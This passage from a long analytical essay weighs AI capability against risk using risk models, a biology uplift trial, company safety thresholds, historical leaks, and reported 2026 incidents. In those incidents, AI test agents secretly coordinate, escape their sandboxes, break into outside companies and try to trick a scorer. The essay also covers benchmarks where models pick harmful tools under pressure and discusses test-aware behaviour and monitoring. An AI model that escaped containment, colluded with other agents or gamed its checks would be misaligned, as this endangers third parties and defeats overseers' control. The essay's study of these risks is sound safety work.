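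The phishing argument shows that a model usually lacks the information to tell good uses from bad ones, but that is not a good reason to ignore capability. If developers can't build a model that helps only honest people, a more capable model will help dishonest people more unless outside defences keep up. Defences may keep up with phishing, because companies have been improving email scanners for two decades, but they may not keep up with an engineered disease, because new remedies reach patients slowly. The argument therefore supports less concern about a capability only where good defences against its misuse already exist.

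Narayanan and Kapoor also want testing to continue. They say it is pointless to ask whether a model can be misused, because the answer is always yes. They want testers to find out what attackers could do with the newest models, such as automating a whole cyberattack, early enough for others to prepare. That is a reason to act on a capability before anyone has misused it, although the action they have in mind is strengthening defences, not restricting the model.

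### From capability to expected harm

To estimate risk from capability, risk modellers trace an attack from start to finish. In Jackson and colleagues' method for cyberattacks, analysts ask how AI changes the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step and the damage if the attack succeeds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has analysts first estimate the risk without language models, using historical rates and incident reports, so they can calculate how much the models add.

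For an attack with three steps, the calculation is

expected yearly harm = N × a × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × D

where N is the number of attackers, a is the number of attempts each makes in a year, p₁ is the chance of getting through the first step, p₂ and p₃ are the chances of getting through each later step after succeeding at the one before, and D is the damage.

Suppose ten gangs each attack a city's hospitals four times a year. To succeed, a gang has to break in, reach the patient records and then disable the backup copies. Stolen passwords let it break in 95% of the time. Once inside, it reaches the records 20% of the time, and when it does, it disables the backups 10% of the time. Each successful attack costs $5 million, so the expected harm is 10 × 4 × 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.1 × $5 million, or $3.8 million a year.

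The gangs use an AI system that can work on its own for four hours. A new version can work for eight, so its capability has doubled by this measure. In this city the hospitals keep their records on a separate network and their backups in a locked room, and the extra hours help only with breaking in. The chance of breaking in rises from 95% to 97.5%, and expected harm rises to $3.9 million.

Another city starts with the same figures, but its hospitals keep records and backups on ordinary servers, and getting through them takes about six hours of skilled work. The new system can finish this work, which the old one could not, so the chances of success at the second and third steps double. Twenty more gangs, which had no skilled member, start attacking, and every gang now has time for eight attempts a year.

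| | Before | After, first city | After, second city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Chance of breaking in | 95% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Chance of then reaching the records | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of then disabling the backups | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Damage per success | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected yearly harm | $3.8 million | $3.9 million | $93.6 million |

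The same improvement raises the risk by less than 3% in one city and multiplies it by almost 25 in the other. Testing the AI system alone could not have shown which would happen. The second city also shows why a modest-looking improvement can be alarming. No single factor in its column more than tripled, but the risk grew much more because the factors are multiplied together.

Unlike the invented figures, real ones would be imprecise. Suppose an analyst might be wrong by a factor of two about each quantity except the chance of breaking in. If all five errors pushed the answer in the same direction, it would be wrong by a factor of 32. Independent errors partly cancel, so a typical overall error would be closer to fivefold. Modellers give each estimate a range and run the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges, which shows the uncertainty but doesn't reduce it. Jackson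 and colleagues expect one input to become harder to get, because as attackers build AI into everything they do, there will be fewer attacks without it to compare with.

### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that a new tool adds compared with a world without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a six-step framework for assessing how much an open-weight model adds to the risk people already face from closed models and older technology such as web search. An analyst should identify the threat and the likely attackers, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence that the model adds to the risk, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against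 these steps and found six incomplete.

They also applied the method and found considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce. They found low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the new models too, and nobody had shown that malicious users had succeeded with open models.

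Kapoor and colleagues' finding about software dates from early 2024. It depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Models have improved enormously since. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in one of its own security tests had used a previously unknown flaw and broken into another company's systems. The episode doesn't refute the 2024 finding, because it didn't involve criminals using open models, but applying that finding to current models would require redoing the analysis.

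Marginal risk is still the right question for many decisions. If every criminal can already buy a system as good as the laboratory's, restricting the laboratory's copy protects nobody. More recent proposals also use this method. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests matching precautions to how a model compares with the best closed models. Open models that exceed them would get the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring, while those well below them would get simplified tests and community self-governance. It also says that most current evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

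Each release that adds risk also raises the baseline against which the next one is judged. Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 10% to the current expected harm, which starts at $1 million a year. If each release adds the full 10%, the first raises expected harm to $1.1 million and the second to $1.21 million. After ten releases it is about $2.6 million, and after twenty it is about $6.7 million, even though no single release added more than the rule allowed.

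*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. Its particular concern is open weights, because a company can quickly withdraw a closed model but nobody can recall published weights. Each open release would then permanently raise the baseline for the next. The 2026 proposal to scale precautions to the closed frontier has a similar problem. A model that needed an outside audit this year could qualify for self-governance two years later, with its abilities unchanged, because closed models had advanced.

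Medical regulators call a similar problem bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated a manufacturer that keeps submitting updates to diagnostic software. Each update makes one of two accuracy measures slightly worse and improves the other by half as much. The manufacturer alternates which measure it worsens, so both are lower after any two updates. When the simulated regulator compared each update only with the latest approved version, it eventually approved software significantly worse than the original. Rules that compared each update with every earlier approved version limited the decline. The obvious equivalent for AI is a limit on total added harm, measured from a fixed date. In the example above, a total limit of 10% would have stopped the second release.

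The drawback of a fixed limit is that, once other companies' releases have used it up, it would block a model that adds nothing to what attackers can already get. But letting every company count its competitors' models as part of the baseline is worse. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and either one would give attackers everything they need. If each company expects the other to release, each correctly calculates that its own release adds nothing, and attackers get the model anyway. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes this trap, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several of the twelve companies it assessed already measure risk relative to competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry.

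*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* prefers marginal risk to total risk for dangers that existed before AI, as long as the increase is given in absolute terms. It notes that if deaths from heart attacks and deaths from shark attacks both rose by 5%, the rise in heart attacks would be far worse. This seems right for judging a single release. But to know how much danger the public is in, someone also has to keep a running total of the risk, and no single company has much reason to do that.

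### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can measure part of the marginal risk directly by giving some people a tool, withholding it from others and comparing what each group accomplishes. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind in biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked alone, without protocols, on tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence.

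The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models made no detectable difference on that measure.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. A statistical model fitted after the trial, which pooled all the tasks, estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that access made success less likely, to 2.62. The same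 statistical model estimated that access made completing all three core tasks only 1.32 times as likely, with a similarly wide interval, so the estimated improvement did not multiply across tasks as it did in the hospital calculation.

Hong and colleagues had planned their trial for completion rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. So few people finished in either group that a true doubling of the odds of success would have had only about a 36% chance of producing a statistically significant result. The trial is therefore decent evidence that these models did not have a very large effect on these people, but only weak evidence against a moderate effect.

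The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Forty per cent of the participants with models never uploaded a photograph for them to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because it is easier to learn how healthy cells look by watching someone handle them. These findings support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that information isn't the main obstacle. They also contrast with earlier tests, on which models had outperformed experts. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet, but being able to write a protocol evidently doesn't guarantee being able to carry it out.

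The trial can't show what later models would do. It ended on 22 August 2025, and GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last few weeks. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held people back, and people are getting better at using them. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, or of what happens when someone builds easier interfaces or laboratory automation around a model. Participants also had an easier task than a real attacker would, because the researchers supplied the laboratory, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to carry out a whole project. The participants were novices, whereas a trained biologist can spot a wrong sequence and ask a better question.

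In the group without AI, about one novice in fifteen completed the core tasks in eight weeks with a search engine and a well-equipped laboratory. A study of marginal risk treats that rate as the baseline and measures only what AI adds to it. But the baseline also matters to anyone worried about how many people could eventually have a biological capability, since that total includes people who could gain it without AI.

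### What the experts expected

Trials cover one or a few steps on the path from capability to catastrophe. The only way to get a figure for the whole path is to ask people, as Saeri and colleagues did in their survey of 272 experts. The experts' estimate for catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities was 21.5% assuming no new precautions, and 12% assuming that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". With those efforts, five of the 24 categories remained above 10%, including dangerous capabilities.

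The experts expected sensible precautions to remove nearly half the risk, so they were not treating capability and risk as the same thing. This fall is weaker evidence of how much precautions would achieve, because the survey didn't specify the measures, different experts may have imagined different ones, and risks that started higher had more room to fall.

The headline figure covers events that might kill no one, such as a severe cyberattack that passes the survey's $100 billion threshold for catastrophe. Forecasting tournaments that asked about far larger death tolls, such as 800 million, produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The survey's estimate for weapons and cyberattacks, a separate category, was 21.0%, almost the same as for dangerous capabilities. The half-point difference doesn't measure the risk from causes other than misuse, because the categories overlap and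 experts rated only risks within their own expertise. The survey also doesn't break its estimates down into attackers, attempts and steps, so readers can't tell which part of the path to catastrophe worried an expert.

### Rules that act on capability

AI companies have mostly based their safety policies on capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two capability levels. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented ones. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

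OpenAI sometimes acts before it has proof that a model has reached a capability level. Its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex treats that model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. In August, the company said it couldn't rule out the Critical level for its unreleased GPT-6 Astra, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed Astra as its first model at that level. Being unable to rule out a capability is a much lower threshold than having demonstrated it, and it moves the burden of proof onto whoever wants fewer precautions. A company that uses this threshold will sometimes restrict a model that couldn't have done the harm.

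Anthropic's thresholds distinguish between kinds of harm and kinds of attacker. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, known as CB-2. Both can be true because a model can help a capable group without making a new kind of weapon possible, so whether it crosses a threshold depends heavily on how the company defines that threshold. A company can also change what it does after a model crosses one. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards are inadequate and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which means competitors can affect the decision even when the threshold doesn't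 mention them.

The strongest argument for such thresholds is practical. A system's capability is the only quantity in the hospital calculation that its developer can test, and the developer can do so before anyone is hurt. It can't count the gangs or find out what they want. Other dangerous industries learned much about safety from accidents. Stelling and colleagues note that this may not work for AI, because some harms could be irreversible or worldwide and abilities may appear before safeguards do. A threshold also commits a company before it has a finished product and a launch date.

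A capability threshold, however, treats the two cities alike. It may impose heavy restrictions where the extra capability makes no difference, and it may be set too high for places where a small improvement would multiply the harm. It also covers only the dangers on its list, and Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they assessed scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown ones. Capability tests can also miss abilities in models that can distinguish a test from real use. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. Across all 65 criteria, the median score was 18% and the best was 34%.

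These faults weaken the case for using a capability level as a measure of risk. They matter much less when it is used as an alarm, just as a smoke detector is useful without measuring how much damage a fire will do. Stelling and colleagues favour pairing each threshold with a required level of protection, and using a risk model to show that the protection would keep the remaining risk acceptable. A company that couldn't reach the required protection would pause. Under this approach, the company would use capability to decide when to act, and would consider the attackers, targets and defences to decide how much to do.

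### Rules that act on outcome or purpose

According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, meaning risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, and to publish their assessments. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to model and estimate risks to society using "state of the art" methods, without specifying those methods. Both ask companies to assess outcomes, as critics of capability thresholds want, but there is no agreed way to estimate outcomes from capabilities. In practice, much of the evidence will still be capability tests. The fines under SB 53, as Stelling and colleagues report, are up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own published framework, and a vague framework is harder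 to violate.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, restricts biological agents and toxins according to their purpose. Its first article bans them if they are "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may keep a deadly bacterium to develop a vaccine, but a government that keeps the same bacterium to attack its neighbours breaks the treaty.

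Purpose is difficult to inspect. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years afterwards, and the convention has never had a system for verifying compliance. Its drafters partly got round this by referring to the "types and quantities" of agents. A few grams of anthrax could be for research, but several tonnes could not. Even a test of purpose therefore relies partly on capability, because what somebody possesses is evidence of what they intend.

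The same test would be hard to apply to the laboratory's flaw-finding system, because a purpose test works best when the people who build a capability are also the ones who will use it. The system has a good peaceful justification, since hospitals are safer when someone finds and repairs the flaws in their software, and an inspector would find nothing wrong with the laboratory's intentions. But if the laboratory gave the system to a million people, the inspector could not infer their intentions from the laboratory's.

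## Harm without a hostile owner: accident, theft and AI systems acting on their own

Even if the laboratory gives its flaw-finding system to nobody and everyone who works there means well, the system could still harm the hospital. An engineer might run it against the hospital's live network by mistake, a thief might copy it, or it might break into the hospital while doing another task that nobody thought dangerous. Things like this have happened, although the best-documented accident involved a biological virus, not software. None of the owners wanted the harm, but most had been careless, so it is fair to ask whether the capability or the carelessness was the problem.

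### An accident at Pirbright

On 3 August 2007, British officials confirmed foot-and-mouth disease in cattle on a farm in Surrey. The disease spreads very easily among cattle, sheep and pigs but hardly ever infects people. This strain came from a 1967 outbreak and survived only in laboratories. A government-funded research institute and Merial, a maker of foot-and-mouth vaccine, were both working with it that summer at Pirbright, a few miles from the farm.

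The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Britain, led the official investigation and reported that September. It couldn't prove how the virus had escaped, but it thought the drains were the likely source. Waste water containing live virus passed through old pipes on its way to a final treatment plant, and inspectors found cracks, tree roots and unsealed manholes along the route. Virus probably leaked into soil that was waterlogged after a very wet July, and lorries from a building project then carried contaminated mud off the site and past the farm. A separate review by the biologist Brian Spratt found that the institute, Merial and the ministry had discussed replacing the pipes for several years, but nobody had funded the work.

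The disease reached eight farms. Iain Anderson's official 2008 review put the cost at £47 million to the government and more than £100 million to the livestock industry. Merial was growing the virus to protect animals from it, so an inspector who checked only its purpose, which is the test under the Biological Weapons Convention, would have found nothing wrong.

Such laboratories may prevent more harm than they cause. In 2001, a foot-and-mouth outbreak that did not come from a laboratory led to the slaughter of more than six million animals and cost Britain about £8 billion, over fifty times as much. Vaccine makers need live virus to prepare for outbreaks like that. This is a good reason to keep the virus, but anyone weighing the benefits still has to count the risk of a leak, even if the staff are honest.

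### The theft of EternalBlue

EternalBlue was a tool for breaking into computers running Microsoft Windows without the user doing anything. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly built it for spying, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, publicly attributed it to the agency in May 2017. Former officials told the Washington Post that the NSA had used it for more than five years and that staff had discussed whether the flaw it exploited was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft.

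On 14 April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool on the internet. How the group got it is not publicly known. On 12 May, a program called WannaCry began using it to spread, locking files and demanding a ransom. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The National Audit Office found that it had disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, and the health department later estimated the cost to the service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide loss run from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion. NotPetya followed on 27 June, starting in Ukraine and spreading to companies around the world. It destroyed data while pretending to hold it for ransom, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and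 the Russian military for NotPetya.

A thief can steal a program by copying it, which leaves the original in place. The owner may therefore not notice the theft, as they would if a warhead went missing, and can't get the copy back. If the thief publishes the program, anyone with an internet connection can obtain it. The arithmetic about many holders then applies, even though the owner never meant to share the capability.

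People did misuse EternalBlue, but the NSA had not chosen them, so no assurance about the agency's own intentions could have covered what they would do. A stronger objection to this example is that WannaCry's victims had had two months to install a repair, which Microsoft published on 14 March, a month before the leak, reportedly after the agency warned it. Attackers can also study a repair to work out what was broken, so someone might have built a similar tool without the Shadow Brokers. That would have taken skill and time, however, whereas the leak supplied a working tool and WannaCry appeared four weeks later. The damage figures still overstate what EternalBlue added, particularly for NotPetya, which could also spread in other ways, including to computers that already had the repair.

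### AI agents that left their tests

A virus in a drain or a stolen program does nothing until water or a person carries it somewhere. An AI agent, a system that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, can escape through its own actions. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, in the episode that CSIS cited.

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to contain their actions. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses for customers to find out what the models could do. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer.

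OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave one another messages, and then a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the intrusion.

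OpenAI brought in two outside investigators from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. The agents believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, and the most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. The scorer OpenAI was using didn't check for cheating, and the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

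About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI had run tens of thousands of agents on the test. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 6% used the board and no more than 3.5% took part in the attack. But the agents influenced one another, so 3.5% is not the chance that an agent acting alone would have attacked someone. Within hours of one agent finding a way to extract data from Hugging Face, hundreds were using it. One agent stopped because it had doubts about harming a real company, then carried on after another posted the word "GO" on the board. Others read the board and refused to take part.

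After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had reviewed more than 141,000 runs, a rate of about one case in 47,000. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest case to April, three months before anyone at the company noticed, and reports that all three models mistakenly assumed they were still inside a simulation. The incidents are closer to Pirbright than to the attack on Hugging Face in that the models did roughly what the testers had asked, but to targets they hadn't intended.

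The figure of one in 47,000 could be misleadingly low, because many of those runs may have had no route to the internet. If so, the rate among runs that did have one was higher. Even at one in 47,000, a company that did a million test runs would have about 21 intrusions. A single well-meaning owner with a million runs can therefore expect as many intrusions as a million holders who run one copy each. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documents dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

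### How often a model chooses the harmful option

A model's ability to break into a server is separate from its propensity to do so on its own. A model may be highly capable and almost never misbehave, or it may readily attempt harmful actions that it lacks the skill to complete.

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, tried to measure propensity separately from capability by giving models pretend capabilities. In each of 979 scenarios, a model has a job to do and two tools that would each finish it, one safe and the other harmful and against the rules. The model's instructions explain what damage the harmful tool would do. The scenarios cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, which includes a model copying itself and acquiring resources. Neither tool is real, so a model needs no knowledge of biology to "use" a dangerous biological technique.

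Every call to the safe tool returns an error message and an assurance that the model did nothing wrong. The model then receives up to twelve messages that put it under increasing pressure. There are six kinds of pressure: a deadline approaches, the company is losing money, or the model stands to lose computing resources, be replaced, gain authority or escape oversight. Applying each kind to 979 scenarios produces 5,874 tasks. A model's score is the percentage of tasks in which it uses the harmful tool at any point, averaged so that the four subject areas count equally.

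The average score across twelve models rose from 18.6% before any pressure to 46.9% by the end. Final scores ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked directly, the models identified the harmful tool as not allowed in more than 99% of cases. Giving the tool a harmless-sounding name raised the average to 64.2%, although the warning about its consequences stayed the same. The score for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. This suggests that some models were responding largely to alarming words in the tool's name.

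These percentages don't predict how often models would do such things in real use. The tools were simulated, and a model that recognised this might have treated the choice as a game, or behaved better because it suspected a test. Real work also usually offers a safe option that sometimes succeeds. The rise from 18.6% to 46.9% can't be attributed to pressure alone, because models under pressure had up to thirteen rounds in which to break the rule, while models without pressure had one. If only 3.5% of the remaining runs had gone wrong in each extra round, that would account for the whole rise. However, Sehwag and colleagues found that for some models, over 90% of the harmful choices came immediately after a pressure message, which is evidence that the pressure itself mattered.

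The scores had a correlation of about 0.10 with a popular ranking of general ability, but the paper describes this in two incompatible ways. In one place, more capable models are slightly more likely to choose the harmful tool, and in another they are slightly safer. With twelve models, a correlation that small is indistinguishable from zero, so these results still show no sign that models become safer simply by becoming more capable, which is the paper's broader conclusion.

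The models in PropensityBench are all from 2025 or earlier, but the attack on Hugging Face looks a little like an unplanned repeat of the experiment with real tools. The agents had a task, the permitted way of doing it kept failing, and they rarely gave up. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

A model's propensity to attack also depends heavily on its set-up. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how likely a model is to break into surrounding systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate of break-ins could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That is encouraging, although "could" suggests a best case. If 700 of 20,000 agents would otherwise have attacked, a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven, and in July one agent's discovery was enough to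 bring in hundreds of others.

### Whether the fault lay in the containment

Someone who thinks capability is blamed too much could describe all these cases as failures of containment. Merial's waste ran through broken pipes, the NSA lost control of its own tool, and the AI companies' tests had routes to the internet. On this view, the lesson is to contain dangerous materials and software more securely.

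In November 2007, live foot-and-mouth virus probably leaked again from Merial's equipment at Pirbright. No animal caught the disease this time, because the site was under tighter controls and the leak stayed within its contained drainage.

An OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know what that activity meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning, which wasn't running on these tests, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The outside investigators could not check that claim because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the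 effectiveness of its safeguards.

But the same lapse does little harm when the capability is weak. If the pipes at Pirbright had carried only killed virus, or one that animals can't pass to each other, the leak would not have caused an outbreak. If they had carried something that spreads between people as easily as foot-and-mouth spreads between cattle, the harm would probably have been much worse than eight infected farms.

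Criminals used WannaCry both with and without EternalBlue, which allows a fairly close comparison. The security company Symantec found that an earlier version, used in February, March and April 2017, was almost identical to the later one but lacked EternalBlue and relied on stolen passwords to spread. It reached only a handful of known organisations, while the version with EternalBlue reached 150 countries. The attackers may also have been trying harder by May, but that is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

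An older model in the same sandbox as the AI agents would have had the same impossible tasks and perhaps the same readiness to cheat. But the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI had tested, and a model that couldn't find such flaws would have stayed in the sandbox and failed. In Anthropic's cases a route to the internet was available, so a weaker model might have got out too, but it might well have failed to break into a real organisation's systems.

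The more harm a capability could do, the more reliable its containment has to be. Suppose a laboratory's containment fails once in a hundred years, and each failure costs £150 million, roughly the cost of Pirbright's failure. The expected loss is £1.5 million a year. If the laboratory switches to an agent whose escape would cost £15 billion, its containment can fail no more than once in 10,000 years if the expected loss is to stay the same. A few decades without a failure would not be enough to confirm a rate that low.

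With AI the problem is worse, because the capability also affects how often containment fails. The virus at Pirbright didn't cause the cracks in the pipes, and a more infectious strain would not have leaked faster. But a model that is better at finding flaws in software is also better at finding flaws in its sandbox, so if a company improves the model without improving the sandbox, containment gets weaker. CyberScoop reports in *OpenAI* (2026) that the company judged the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security, meaning that the agents acted against its intentions. Propensity therefore mattered too, and better security would have addressed only part of the problem.

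None of this shows that the owners should have given up the capability. Britain kept working with foot-and-mouth virus at Pirbright and later built new laboratories there, which was probably right. Where containment is cheap and well understood, improving it is usually the best response. The objection is wrong only when people use it to dismiss the capability as irrelevant. A capability's power determines how much harm a mistake does and, for AI, partly determines how likely a mistake is.

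### Models kept inside the company

If releasing the most powerful models is risky, companies could keep them in-house, which would reduce the number of holders. In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios in November, Mills (2026) reported that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to do this with future models, and whether to train new ones at all. Her sources said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, which had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

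The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, so readers can't tell what tests the sources saw, how many colleagues agree with them, or whether they had other reasons for speaking. The phrase "difficult, if not impossible, to contain" could describe anything from a model that occasionally cheats to one that escapes every sandbox. But the general worry doesn't depend on these sources, since OpenAI has said publicly that an unreleased model drove the attack on Hugging Face. Neither company dismissed the concern in its reply. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and an OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases.

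A dangerous capability does seem to be a reason for concern even if no one misuses it. A company that doesn't release a model prevents most outsiders from misusing it, but staff can still make mistakes, thieves can still copy it, and the model can still act on its own. Some of these risks may be greater inside the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that internal models often have access to sensitive systems, including the code and computers used to train their successors. Staff may also use versions without the usual safety filters, and outsiders have little chance to examine any of this. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before the public heard of it.

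California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, but neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. Delaney and colleagues propose that companies report whether a model has the means, motive and opportunity to cause serious harm. Companies would also answer these questions about employees who might steal or misuse the model, but in a confidential annex so that the answers don't help a dishonest employee.

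The argument that a model lacks the means to cause harm is the most likely to stop being true as models improve. The argument that it lacks the opportunity depends on how well its controls withstood the latest attempt to defeat them. Delaney and colleagues expect evidence about motive to matter most eventually, because a sufficiently capable model with wide access will have both means and opportunity. That evidence is hard to get, since models sometimes behave well only because they detect a test. Capability thresholds mostly address means, so a company that reports only which thresholds its model has crossed leaves out much of the evidence about opportunity and motive.

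Under the proposal, a company would update its safety argument within 14 days if the risk had increased, and report every three months in any case. It would also have to present the strongest arguments against its own conclusions. It would need to show only that internal use added no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems and other tools already available to the public. As with other tests of marginal risk, the baseline would rise whenever a more dangerous model became public.

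The incidents of 2026 suggest that a useful report would also cover training and testing. OpenAI was already monitoring most of its employees' use of coding agents, so a report about ordinary staff use could have been accurate and reassuring while missing the tests from which the agents escaped. The report would also state what share of runs the company monitors and how quickly somebody responds to an alarm. Incident counts should come with the number of runs in which the model had a chance to do harm. Three incidents in 141,000 runs would be much more worrying if only a hundred of the sandboxes had a route to the internet than if all of them did.

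An AI system can also cause harm without a bad motive. Delaney and colleagues deliberately exclude failures in which a model simply makes a mistake. Anthropic's three incidents are hard to classify this way, because the models intended to break into something but thought the target was part of the exercise. Even if a company showed that its model never tries to hurt anyone, the model could still make this mistake.

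Someone other than the company should be able to check the answers. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. The investigation at OpenAI was a start. The investigators took no payment from the company and had about 1,300 transcripts, but nearly all of their data came from a single week, 7 to 13 July. The agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July, after that week ended.

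## Whether being exposed to an unused capability is itself a wrong

The risk of accidents, thefts and attacks is a reason to worry about a capability in advance. But suppose the laboratory has deleted its flaw-finding system after a year in which none of these happened. Do the hospital's patients, who never heard of the system, still have grounds to complain that it put them at risk that year?

Exposing people to a danger seems to wrong them in at least some cases, even if nothing happens to them. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, describes a woman who walks into her sleeping housemate's room, points a revolver at her, plays one round of Russian roulette and leaves when no bullet fires. She never does it again. Bowen assumes that everyone will think this matters morally, and it would be strange to disagree, even if the housemate never finds out.

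The housemate could complain that the woman harmed her, leaving her worse off, or that the woman wronged her by violating her right to better treatment. The difference matters for compensation, because many people think a wrongdoer owes it only to someone who also suffered harm. Rowe points out in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* that many more people could therefore claim compensation if risk were itself a harm.

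The patients' case differs from the housemate's because nobody aimed the system at the hospital. Arguments about pure risk therefore apply to the patients only if the system raised their chance of injury at some point during the year, which depends on how likely anyone was to misuse it or lose control of it. Arguments about domination don't depend on added risk, because the objection is to the laboratory's power over the patients, even if it was never going to use that power.

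### The aeroplane, the trap and the target

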